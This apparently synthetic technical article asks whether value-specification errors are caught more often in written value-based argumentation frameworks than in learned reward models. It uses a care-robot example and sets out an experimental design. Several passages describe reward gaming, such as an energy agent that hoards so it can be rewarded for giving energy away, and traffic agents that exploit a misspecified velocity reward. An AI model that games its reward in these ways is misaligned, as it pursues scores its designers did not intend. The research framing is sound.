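# Testing whether value-specification errors are caught more often in explicit arguments than in learned reward models

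## Two ways to specify what an agent should value

An artificial agent that chooses its own actions, such as a care robot or a program that manages a building's electricity, needs some standard of what counts as a good action. Its developers can rarely list the right action for every situation, so they specify a general set of values or a scoring rule and leave the agent to work out or learn what follows from it. A *specification error* is a difference between what the developers intended the agent to pursue and what it would pursue by following the specification.

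People usually discover value-specification errors late, after a trained agent does something odd and an investigation traces the behaviour back to the specification. This is *behaviour-based discovery*. The alternative is *inspection*, in which people look for errors in the specification itself, by reading it or trying test cases on it, before any agent trains on it. How well inspection works presumably depends on the form of the specification. At one extreme, people write down arguments for and against actions, state which value each argument promotes, and rank the values. At the other, a neural network learns a scoring rule from human judgments, and nobody writes down any values. Advocates of written arguments hold that mistakes in them are easier to see and to contest. This is intuitively plausible, but only an experiment can settle it, because it is a claim about what human readers notice.

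### Values written as arguments

Formal work on argument in AI mostly builds on the argumentation frameworks that Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by an accepted argument. This works well enough for matters of fact, but questions about what to do often end in stalemate, with two arguments attacking each other and no ground for choosing between them. Trevor Bench-Capon gives the example of taxation in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both camps may agree about the effects of taxation and that equality and enterprise are both good, but disagree about which matters more.

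His *value-based argumentation framework* (VAF) adds that missing piece. It has five parts, $\langle AR, attacks, V, val, P\rangle$:

- $AR$ is a finite set of arguments.
- $attacks$ is the relation that holds when one argument conflicts with another. No argument attacks itself.
- $V$ is a set of values, such as equality or safety.
- $val$ assigns to each argument the value that accepting it would promote or defend.
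- $P$ is a set of audiences. An audience, in this technical sense, is simply an ordering of the values.

An attack need not succeed. A successful attack is a *defeat*, and whether an attack succeeds depends on the audience $a$:

$$A \text{ defeats}_a\ B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad attacks(A,B)\ \text{ and not }\ val(B) >_a val(A).$$

An attack fails only if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacking argument. So an attack always succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has not ranked their values.

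One finds what an audience should accept by removing the failed attacks and treating what is left as an ordinary argumentation framework. Arguments that nothing attacks are accepted, and any arguments they defeat are rejected. This may leave further arguments unattacked, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. Bench-Capon proved that this yields exactly one non-empty set of accepted arguments, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for a single value. The result also requires the audience to rank the values that meet in a cycle. Modgil and Bench-Capon ensure this in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* by defining an audience as a total ordering of values. If two values were unranked relative to each other, a conflict between two arguments that promote them and attack each other would stay unresolved. Factual arguments are assigned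 the value "fact", which every audience must rank first, because ranking another value above it would be wishful thinking.

This definition does not produce the arguments themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* provides a template for practical reasoning, that is, reasoning about what to do. In circumstances R, the agent should perform action A, which will bring about new circumstances S, which realise a goal G, which promotes a value V. Goal and value are separate because the value is the reason for wanting the goal, and two people may share a goal for different reasons. An argument of this form establishes its conclusion only provisionally. The template comes with seventeen critical questions, and a bad answer to any of them gives rise to an attack. They include whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action will have the stated consequences, whether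 the goal really promotes the value, and whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value.

The same two researchers sort these challenges into two groups in a 2016 paper, *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*. Challenges to an argument's soundness are that the facts are wrong or that the action will not do what its proponent expects. Challenges to the action's desirability are that it demotes something more important or that a better alternative exists. Only challenges to desirability leave room for legitimate disagreement between people who rank values differently.

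### A care robot and a refused dose

Suppose that a robot in a care home brings a patient a dose of medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot can call a clinician or leave the matter there. Three arguments bear on the choice:

- **A1.** The robot should call the clinician, because a missed dose may harm the patient. Value: safety.
- **A2.** The robot should respect the refusal and not call. Value: autonomy.
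- **A3.** A confused refusal is not a real choice. Value: autonomy.

A1 and A2 attack each other, since the robot cannot follow both. A3 attacks A2. The people responsible rank autonomy above safety.

A1 fills the template directly: the patient has refused (R), the robot calls (A), a clinician learns of the missed dose (S) and can assess the risk (G), which promotes safety (V). A2 comes from asking whether the call has a side effect that demotes another value. A3 comes from asking whether A2's goal promotes its stated value, since honouring a refusal does little for the autonomy of somebody who did not understand what they were refusing. A3 applies only when the patient is confused, so a further step, the *grounding* of the specification, must determine from the robot's observations whether A3 applies.

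If the patient is lucid, A3 does not apply. A1's attack on A2 fails because A2 promotes the higher-ranked value, while A2's attack on A1 succeeds. The accepted set is {A2}, so the robot does not call. If the patient is confused, A3 applies and nothing attacks it. Its attack on A2 succeeds because both arguments promote autonomy. With A2 defeated, nothing defeats A1, so the accepted set is {A1, A3} and the robot calls, even though safety still ranks below autonomy.

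Now consider three mistakes that somebody might make in writing this down. They might leave out A3, label A3 "safety", or reverse the ordering.

| Specification | Lucid patient | Confused patient |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | {A2}: no call | {A1, A3}: call |
| A3 deleted | {A2}: no call | {A2}: **no call** |
| A3 labelled "safety" | {A2}: no call | {A2, A3}: **no call** |
| Safety ranked above autonomy | {A1}: **call** | {A1, A3}: call |

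Deleting A3 leaves confused patients without a call. The two remaining arguments form a tidy framework with a defensible ordering, and nothing in it shows that an argument is missing. A single argument can matter this much because accepting it can change which other arguments are accepted along a chain of attacks. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a standard case from moral philosophy, in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Three arguments support the conclusion that Hal may take the insulin and must compensate her. With a fourth argument, that nobody should die because they are poor, anyone who ranks life above property would conclude that Hal need not compensate her, even though the other three arguments are unchanged.

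Giving A3 the wrong label affects the robot's behaviour in the same way as deleting it. Labelled as an argument for safety, A3 can no longer defeat A2, because autonomy ranks above safety. The definitions allow two conflicting arguments to both be accepted when the attack between them fails, so the robot accepts that the refusal is not a real choice and still respects it. A3 challenges the soundness of A2, but with this label its success depends on how safety ranks against autonomy. Labelling A3 "fact" would have done no harm, because fact ranks above every value.

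Choosing labels of this kind usually takes judgment. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil model the fable in which an ant refuses food to a grasshopper who sang all summer. If refusing is labelled as promoting the ant's pleasure and giving as protecting the grasshopper's life, the ant ought to give. If refusing is labelled as promoting justice and giving as promoting mercy, the same refusal is much easier to defend. A reader who finds a surprising label therefore has to decide whether it is a mistake or a moral judgment.

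Reversing the order makes the robot call after every refusal, so no patient's decision ever stands. The robot treats confused patients the same either way, because for them A1 is what Bench-Capon calls objectively acceptable: every audience accepts it, however it ranks the values. Each of the three mistakes is therefore invisible in one of the two kinds of case, and anyone watching the robot on a ward with few confused patients could wait a long time to see a fault with A3.

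### Values learned from choices

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a numerical score to what an agent does. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the agent's *policy*, its way of choosing actions, to raise the total score. People write some reward functions by hand, as formulas. Nobody has a formula for an aim such as proper respect for a patient's wishes, so developers instead train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to give the score, usually from human choices between pairs of outputs.

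*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which has three steps that repeat. People compare pairs of short stretches of the agent's recent behaviour and say which they prefer. The reward model adjusts to fit those choices. The policy then trains on the rewards that the model gives out. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ to two stretches of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

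$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the option the person chose and $y^-$ is the one they turned down.

In the example of the confused patient, suppose the model scores the call at 2.0 and not calling at 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that a rater will prefer the call. If the rater does, the loss on that pair is about 0.20. If the rater prefers not calling, the loss is about 1.70, and training narrows the gap. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the gap matters, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

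A well-trained model of this sort would score the call higher for confused patients and lower for lucid ones, as the three arguments require, but nobody could point to the part of it that corresponds to A3. One difficulty is that the training data record which option a rater preferred but not why. The reason may have been a poor one, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *ToolRM* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model that has already been fine-tuned and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. The network's weights, often billions of them, jointly determine that score, so no single weight represents an argument, and nothing labels the group of weights that might represent autonomy.

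A reward model contains something like a value ordering, though nobody chose it. Imagine that half the raters would call a clinician after any refusal and the other half never would. The model has to fit one scale of scores to both groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons in this way applies a hidden rule for weighing people against each other, rather than recovering a neutral human preference. That rule depends on who labelled which pairs and on the loss function. In a VAF, the corresponding decision is written down as a line of text, ideally with the name of the person who made it.

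Developers also can't assume that two reward models with the same purpose contain the same values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and Kirk (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or fragment of a word) to value-laden prompts. Models trained on similar objectives differed substantially, and their scores shifted with the framing of the prompt.

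Researchers are building tools for looking inside reward models, so the claim that these networks cannot be read needs qualifying. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, re-expresses a reward model's internal activity as a set of more interpretable features whose influence on the score people can adjust. These features are evidence about what affects the score, but they are not the same as reasons somebody gave, and a person still has to interpret them. Anyone can also query a reward model with test cases without understanding its weights.

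### The claim that written arguments expose mistakes

The computer scientist Rémy Chaput (2023) argues in *Using argumentation to design reward functions* that lawyers, philosophers, domain experts and users, as well as programmers, should help choose an AI system's values, and that a mathematical reward function is hard for such a mixed group to discuss. He proposes computing the reward from a graph of arguments, which he says makes it "easier to grasp what the function is doing". He also says that because the graph shows conflicts explicitly, it can reduce *reward gaming* (or *reward hacking*), in which an agent scores well through behaviour that its designers did not want.

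His thesis develops the argument in a chapter called *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, where the agents manage energy for buildings on a simulated local grid. Suppose one agent learns to hoard at one moment so that it can give the energy away at the next and collect a reward for generosity. An observer who saw only the rewards, in a run such as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, might suspect a problem without knowing what it was. Seeing the active arguments alternate between "stored too much energy" and "gave a lot of energy" would make the problem clear. The designer could then fix it by adding an argument that is active whenever the agent has just hoarded and that attacks the argument in favour of its gift.

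The example, which the chapter acknowledges is fictional, supports a narrower claim than the one about inspection. In it, arguments speed up the diagnosis only after the agent has learned to hoard and its behaviour has revealed the error. A reader who studied the graph beforehand might well not have noticed that an argument was missing. Chaput's graphs also differ from a VAF in that each value has its own graph, and a numerical step outside the graphs, such as taking the average or the minimum, combines the results. For the care robot, a mistaken priority between autonomy and safety would be in that step, so a reader of the graphs would not find it.

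The chapter itself offers some evidence of the difficulty of formulas, apparently by accident. It suggests the reward $R = consumed - (average \times 1.1)$ to express the idea that a household should not consume more than 110% of the average. The formula makes sense as a quantity to minimise, but it has the wrong sign for a reward, so an agent that maximises it will consume as much as it can. This slip fits Chaput's complaint about mathematical rewards, although the formula is short enough for a careful reader to catch it.

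In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) start from the right to challenge a decision, which guidelines and some laws already require. They call a system contestable if it can explain itself, the challenger can give grounds, the two can interact, and the system can then correct any faults the challenge exposes. They consider computational argumentation "ideally suited" to meeting these conditions. People may contest a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. In the care home, a daughter might contest the output because nobody called when her father refused his tablets, the reasoning because the label on A3 let his refusal stand, or the model because it ranks autonomy first for anybody.

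Leofante and colleagues illustrate this with a set of rules for granting loans. An applicant who is employed and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only the continuously employed get a loan. They suggest that a bank manager or regulator who inspects the rules may realise that the definition is biased against people who took parental leave. A tool that only reported "career breaks" as the influential feature would give a refused applicant weaker grounds for complaint than the rule itself. The example illustrates the inspection claim clearly, but its specification is three plain rules with no attacks and no ordering of values, so any advantage it has belongs to readable specifications in general. Leofante and colleagues also treat contestation as happening after training, and they leave it to future work "to provide evidence of our claim".

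Both cases show that written arguments are legible, at least in the sense that whatever determines the verdict is written down. They don't show whether people catch errors in those arguments. Chaput's chapter treats even ease of understanding as a hypothesis that no user study has tested. It also mentions that doctors found MYCIN, an early medical expert system, difficult to understand even though it could display the chain of rules behind its advice.

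Catching an error in the care robot's arguments takes more than reading them. To catch the wrong label on A3, a reader has to notice the label, remember that autonomy ranks higher, work out that the attack on A2 now fails, follow the consequence through to A1, and recognise that nobody wanted the result. To catch the missing A3, the reader has to think of confused patients without any prompt from the text. A tester who knows nothing about a reward model's weights can describe a confused patient, compare the scores for calling and not calling, and see at once that not calling scores higher. The same test works on the written arguments, so reading them has an advantage only if it catches errors beyond those that test cases already find.

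Legibility can also lead readers to report errors that don't exist. The rule that autonomy outranks safety is easy to read, and many readers, perhaps including a nurse or the patient's family, will think it wrong. If the people responsible for the robot intended that rule, those readers have found a disagreement about values rather than a specification error.

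## Defining an error and scoring its detection

A specification error is a mismatch between a specification and the intention behind it, so a value ordering that is correct in one care home can be an error in another. To count the errors that reviewers catch, an experimenter needs a record of the intention that is separate from the specification, and a rule for comparing the two.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defines a reward function as human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, meaning whole courses of behaviour. This rule is suitable here because the ordering represents the intention and favours neither form of specification. For the care robot, the ordering would rank calling above not calling when a confused patient refuses a dose, and not calling above calling when a lucid patient refuses one. Both a set of arguments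 and a reward model can be checked for whether they reproduce those two preferences.

### Where the intention comes from

An experimenter can fix the intention in advance, build a specification that matches it, and plant an error in a copy. This gives the most reliable answer key, but not a complete one. In *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026) asked 38 master's students to inspect software requirements into which experts had injected defects. The students also found valid defects that the experts hadn't listed, and the researchers added these to the key so that students wouldn't lose marks for reporting them. Readers of written arguments will probably report more unplanned flaws than people who query a reward model, so a key limited to planted errors could bias the comparison against arguments. Judges who don't know whether a report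 concerns an argument or a reward model should decide whether each unplanned flaw is real.

Most specifications already in use have no recorded intention. A panel can decide by agreement what counts as an error in them, but agreement may be hard to get. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's written specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Most disagreements arose from different readings of the specification's principles rather than from oversight. People might agree more than these models did, but if a panel votes between two defensible readings, the vote only determines which one is scored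 as an error.

The best main standard for identifying errors is an intention fixed by the experimenter, and a panel can check that outsiders recognise planted departures from it as errors. Harm that appears later is persuasive evidence, but it is a poor standard for this comparison. It would count only errors that had already shown up in behaviour, so behaviour-based discovery would score perfectly by construction. A harmful action may also come from faulty grounding or unfinished training, even when the specification is correct.

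None of this would be necessary if a specification were a reliable record of what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain why it isn't. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind. The robot later meets lava, which her reward does not penalise, and drives into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, made with a particular environment in view. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If the designer's true weights are $w^*$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

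$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde M$ is the environment she has in mind, $\tilde\phi$ is the average features of the paths that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take there, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. In other words, people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the situations they are thinking about. Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever she writes. Her true weight on lava drops out of the formula, and her reward carries no information about it.

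In simulation, robots avoided lava more often when they planned for the worst reward compatible with Alice's than when they took her reward literally. The robots that planned for the worst would also avoid unfamiliar things that happened to be good. The model of the designer is simple, since it assumes that her errors are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left tests with human designers to later work.

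The care robot's specification without A3 is like Alice's reward. The specification accurately records what someone thinking only of lucid patients wants. An experimenter should therefore write down which situations the intention covers, as well as the preferences within them. Otherwise, nobody can say whether the missing argument about confused patients is an error.

### Kinds of error

Software engineers have long sorted mistakes in written requirements by type. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017), for example, uses the categories ambiguity, extraneous information, inconsistent information, incorrect fact and omission. In the project it describes, omissions and incorrect facts made up more than 60% of the defects.

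In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of mistake in reward functions, using traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants to shorten commutes and to limit carbon emissions by reducing acceleration. A reward that penalises acceleration too lightly is a misweighting. A reward that replaces commute time with average velocity has the wrong ontology, because it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A reward that monitors velocity only on highways has the wrong scope and pushes congestion onto local streets.

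Putting the two traditions together gives five kinds of error that an experimenter can plant in both forms of specification.

| Kind of error | In the arguments | In the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted consideration | A3 is missing | Scores take no account of confusion |
| Wrong priority | Safety ranks above autonomy | Calling scores higher after every refusal |
| Consideration tied to the wrong value | A3 has the label "safety" | Confusion counts only as a sign of medical risk, too weakly to change the choice |
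| Irrelevant feature rewarded | An extra argument against calling applies whenever the refusal is polite | Not calling scores higher when the refusal is polite |
| Wrong scope | A3 applies only to patients with a dementia diagnosis | Confusion affects scores only if the chart records dementia |

The match between arguments and reward models is weakest when a consideration is tied to the wrong value. In an argument, anyone can read the word that names the wrong value. A reward model has no labels, so the error appears only as a pattern of scores, which looks much like an omission. A tester could separate the two errors by varying how dangerous the missed dose is and checking whether confusion affects the scores at all.

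Some errors have no natural counterpart in the other form. A value ordering contains ranks but no quantities, so it cannot express the mistake of valuing autonomy 20% too little. A planted wrong priority should therefore be a complete reversal in both forms. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, describes two faults that arise when arguments for a single value attack each other in a cycle. If the number of arguments is odd, none of them can be accepted, which he likens to a paradox. If it is even, there are two acceptable sets and no rational ground for choosing between them. A reward model gives every option a number, so the worst it can produce is a tie. Ambiguous wording is likewise specific to texts, and arbitrary scores for inputs unlike the training data are specific to learned models. Experimenters can study these errors separately but should exclude them from a comparison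 of matched ones.

The kind of error also affects how often people find it. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors using the paper's own review technique found 92.4% of planted omissions, 60.5% of inconsistencies, 45.2% of ambiguities and 42.6% of incorrect facts. Inspectors using a comparison technique found far fewer of the omissions (32.2%) but almost as many of the inconsistencies (54.8%). A single overall detection rate would mostly reflect the mix of errors the experimenter planted, so results should be reported separately for each kind of error.

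### Errors that change no decision yet

Some differences between a specification and the intention are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue changes to a reward function that leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$:

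$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ can be almost any function of the state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Summing the discounted rewards along a path cancels every $\Phi$ term except the first, so the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and the agent cannot affect that amount. $R$ and $R'$ may therefore differ in nearly every number and still make the same behaviour optimal. A specification error is a difference in what the agent would pursue, so such a difference in numbers is not an error, and a reviewer who flags it has raised a false alarm. Developers may also depart from the literal measure of success on purpose. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* points out that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise can be hard to learn from.

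A *latent error* changes no decision in the agent's current circumstances but would change one in other situations that the intention covers. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards for transitions that cannot occur in an environment do not affect the best policy there. If the care robot cannot reach the upper floor, its reward model may give absurd scores to behaviour on that floor, with no visible effect until the home installs a lift.

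Written arguments can also contain latent errors. *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* (2026) discusses when two argumentation frameworks remain interchangeable regardless of what is later added to both. Under stable semantics, a standard account of which sets of arguments are acceptable, one can always safely remove an attack only if the attacking argument also attacks itself. A VAF has no such arguments, so for a given audience, there is always some possible addition after which a missing defeat changes which sets are acceptable, even if it makes no difference today.

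The care robot is an example of how this can happen. When a patient is confused, the robot calls whether safety or autonomy is ranked first, so a reversed ordering is latent on a ward where every patient is confused. Suppose somebody adds A4, which attacks A3 on the grounds that this patient refused the drug in writing while lucid (value: autonomy). A4 defeats A3, leaving only A1 against A2. If autonomy is ranked first, A2 wins and the robot respects the refusal. If safety is ranked first, A1 wins and the robot calls. A4 is a sensible argument, but adding it makes an existing error in the ordering affect what the robot does.

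Whether an error is latent can also depend on the agent. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine misspecified rewards and found that only five lowered the true reward. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average velocity, but the true aim was short commutes. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving faster but left its passengers stuck.

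Behaviour-based discovery cannot find latent errors, which have no effect on behaviour, so the proportion of planted errors that are latent could determine the result of the comparison. To prevent this, an experimenter can run the intended and faulty specifications on a fixed set of situations, record where their decisions differ, and report results for active errors, which change decisions, separately from results for latent ones.

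### Scoring the reviewers

The simplest task for a reviewer is to say whether a specification is faulty. The *detection rate* $H$ is the share of faulty specifications that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* $FA$ is the share of sound ones that the reviewer flags by mistake. The test needs both rates because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error, a problem also described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's work with AI.

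*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) shows that groups with similar detection rates can have very different false-alarm rates. In its example, 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices compared difficult pairs of prints. Examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and novices 70%, so novices look nearly as good on detection rate alone. But novices also declared a match for 52% of the pairs that came from different fingers, compared with 12% for examiners.

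Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, $d'$, and separates it from the reviewer's general readiness to flag things, the *criterion* $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(FA)\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every specification and flags it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. $d'$ is then the difference between the reviewer's average suspicion of faulty specifications and of sound ones, in standard deviations. A $d'$ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. A positive $c$ indicates that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, as are readers who tend to approve faulty specifications.

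Suppose that two reviewers each examine 20 faulty and 20 sound specifications.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty specifications flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound specifications flagged | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| $z(H)$ | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| $z(FA)$ | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.55 | 0.51 |

Reviewer A catches more errors but is much worse at telling faulty specifications from sound ones. A catches more because A flags more specifications of both kinds.

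A misses 4 errors and raises 12 false alarms, while B misses 8 and raises 2, so A's verdicts are still preferable if a miss does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. But it would be better to ask B to be more suspicious. If B's $d'$ stayed the same, it could catch 16 faulty specifications with about 5 false alarms. How suspicious a reviewer should be also depends on how common errors are. If only one specification in twenty were faulty, a miss would have to do more than 47.5 times as much harm as a false alarm for A's verdicts to be preferable.

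If B had flagged no sound specifications, $z(FA)$ would be infinite. A common correction adds half a count to the flags and one to the number of specifications, which turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21. Robson and colleagues advise using equal numbers of the two kinds of case and recording "inconclusive" answers separately. They also collected confidence ratings on a 12-point scale, which allow an analysis that does not assume normal curves.

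A reviewer can flag a real error for the wrong reason. Broccia and colleagues therefore asked students where each defect was and why it was a defect, and gave no credit for a correct location with an unrelated reason. The average F1 score, which combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of defects found, was 0.464 out of 1. Students with strong working memory and spatial ability found fewer defects when they had diagrams alongside the text, but explained them better. The result for finding defects met only a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

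A reviewer of the care robot's arguments can point to the label on A3, but a reward model has no comparable line. To measure *location* fairly, reviewers of either form can describe the situations in which the robot will choose wrongly and the consideration it mishandles. A description is correct if it picks out the right cases from a set the reviewer has not seen.

*Repair* is a stricter test than location. A reviewer who notices that a mislabelled A3 leaves confused patients without a call might rank safety above autonomy. The robot would then call for confused patients, but it would also override every lucid refusal. A repair should count as successful only if it restores the intended decisions and changes none that were already right. Restoring A3's "autonomy" label passes this test, and so does labelling it "fact".

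*Time and cost to detection* should cover everything a method needs, including training an agent if the method relies on watching one. When a session ends before the reviewer finds the error, the analyst knows only that detection would have taken longer than the session. Leaving out these cases would overstate the performance of a method that finds easy errors quickly but never finds hard ones.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, and the size of an error in a reward model's scores is a poor guide to its harm. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large *regret*, meaning that the policy gets far less true reward than the best policy would. This can happen because training moves the agent's behaviour away from the data on which the model was accurate.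 *Severity* should therefore depend on the harm done by the resulting decisions. If each error is weighted by severity, the weighted detection rate is the total weight of the errors caught divided by the total weight of all errors. For example, if nine errors have weight 1 and a tenth has weight 11, a reviewer who misses only the tenth has a detection rate of 90% but a weighted rate of 45%. Some errors may be too serious to average at all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a scoring scheme in which a critical failure caps the result of a task, however good the rest of the work is.

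## Designing a fair comparison

An experiment that asks one group of people to read written arguments and another to watch an agent trained on a reward model would not show whether arguments make errors easier to see, because the groups differ in two respects. The readers have arguments and inspect them before any training, while the watchers have a reward model and see only the agent's behaviour. Suppose the readers catch 60% of the planted errors and the watchers catch 30%. A third group that queried the reward model with test cases might also catch 60%. The whole advantage would then come from inspection, and developers could get it without writing any arguments.

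### Crossing form with method

To separate the two influences, the experimenter varies the form of the specification and the method of detection independently. This gives four groups.

| | Inspection | Behaviour-based discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments** | Reviewers read the arguments and try test cases on them | Reviewers watch an agent that learned from a reward computed from the arguments |
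| **Reward model** | Reviewers try test cases and compare the scores | Reviewers watch an agent that learned from the reward model |

Both inspection groups can try test cases, but only one also has arguments to read, so the difference between the groups' results measures what reading adds.

If $p$ is the detection rate in each group, the main result is

$$(p_{\text{arguments, inspected}} - p_{\text{model, inspected}}) - (p_{\text{arguments, watched}} - p_{\text{model, watched}}).$$

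The first bracket is the advantage of arguments under inspection. The second should be close to zero if the two specifications express the same intentions and contain the same error, because agents that learn from them should then act alike. A large difference between the groups watching the two agents would suggest that the specifications don't match or that one agent trained badly. The same subtraction works with the sensitivity $d'$, which accounts for false alarms, in place of the detection rate.

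### An agent that learns from arguments

One of the four groups needs an agent that learns from arguments, which requires a way to turn arguments into a reward. Chaput's argument graphs for the simulated energy grid use the *AJAR* framework (2023). *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* explains that in AJAR, a program called a judging agent holds the graph for each value, and every argument has a condition that determines whether it applies. If a household used 27% more energy than average, the arguments "10% more than average" and "20% more than average" apply, but "30% more than average" does not.

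The judging agent removes the arguments that don't apply, then uses the same repeated procedure as a VAF, but without an ordering of values, to decide which of the rest to accept. It then counts the accepted arguments for the action, $p$, and against it, $c$. The simplest counting rule gives a reward of $p/(p+c)$, or 0.5 if both counts are zero.

In this framework, the care robot might combine safety and autonomy by taking an average. The safety graph supports calling and opposes not calling. The autonomy graph does the reverse, but A3 attacks both of its arguments when the patient is confused.

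| Patient and action | Safety | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, call | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lucid, no call | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Confused, call | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Confused, no call | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The robot learns to call when a patient is confused, but when the patient is lucid the two actions tie. They also tie if the two values are combined by taking their minimum instead of their average. To make the robot respect a lucid refusal, the designer has to give autonomy more weight, say 0.6 against 0.4, and this weight then takes the place of the value ordering. AJAR therefore shows that agents can learn from argument-based rewards, but it can't serve as the explicit specification in this comparison, because it has no written ordering into which a wrong priority could be inserted.

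Agents in the grid experiments earned average rewards above 0.9 with every counting rule and every way of combining values tested. The chapter also describes a weakness that could mislead watchers. Suppose an argument counts in favor of any household whose use is at most 10% above the average. An agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no credit, so it may stop improving. A watcher might then mistake this training problem for a specification error.

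A simpler solution for the care robot is to keep the VAF whole and give the agent a reward of 1 when it takes the action that the accepted arguments support, and 0 otherwise. This keeps the value ordering as text. An experimenter who wants a larger setting can still reuse parts of *AJAR*, whose open-source code includes the grid simulator. Chaput has also published a web app for drawing the argument graphs.

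### Two controls for readability

Arguments differ from a neural reward model in that people write them, people can read them, and they have the structure of arguments. If reviewers find more errors in the arguments, any of these differences could be the reason, so the experiment needs two further forms of specification.

A hand-written numerical reward is explicit but contains no arguments. For the care robot, let $L$ be 1 if the patient is lucid and 0 if the patient is confused. One suitable reward is

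$$R(\text{call}) = 1 - 2L, \qquad R(\text{no call}) = 0.$$

The intended score for calling is $1-2L$, where $L$ is 1 if the patient is lucid and 0 if confused, so calling scores −1 for a lucid patient and 1 for a confused one. Replacing $1-2L$ with −1 ignores confusion, and replacing it with $2-L$ puts safety first by making the score positive even for a lucid patient. If reviewers catch these errors as often as the same errors in arguments, the benefit comes from writing the specification down, and argument adds little.

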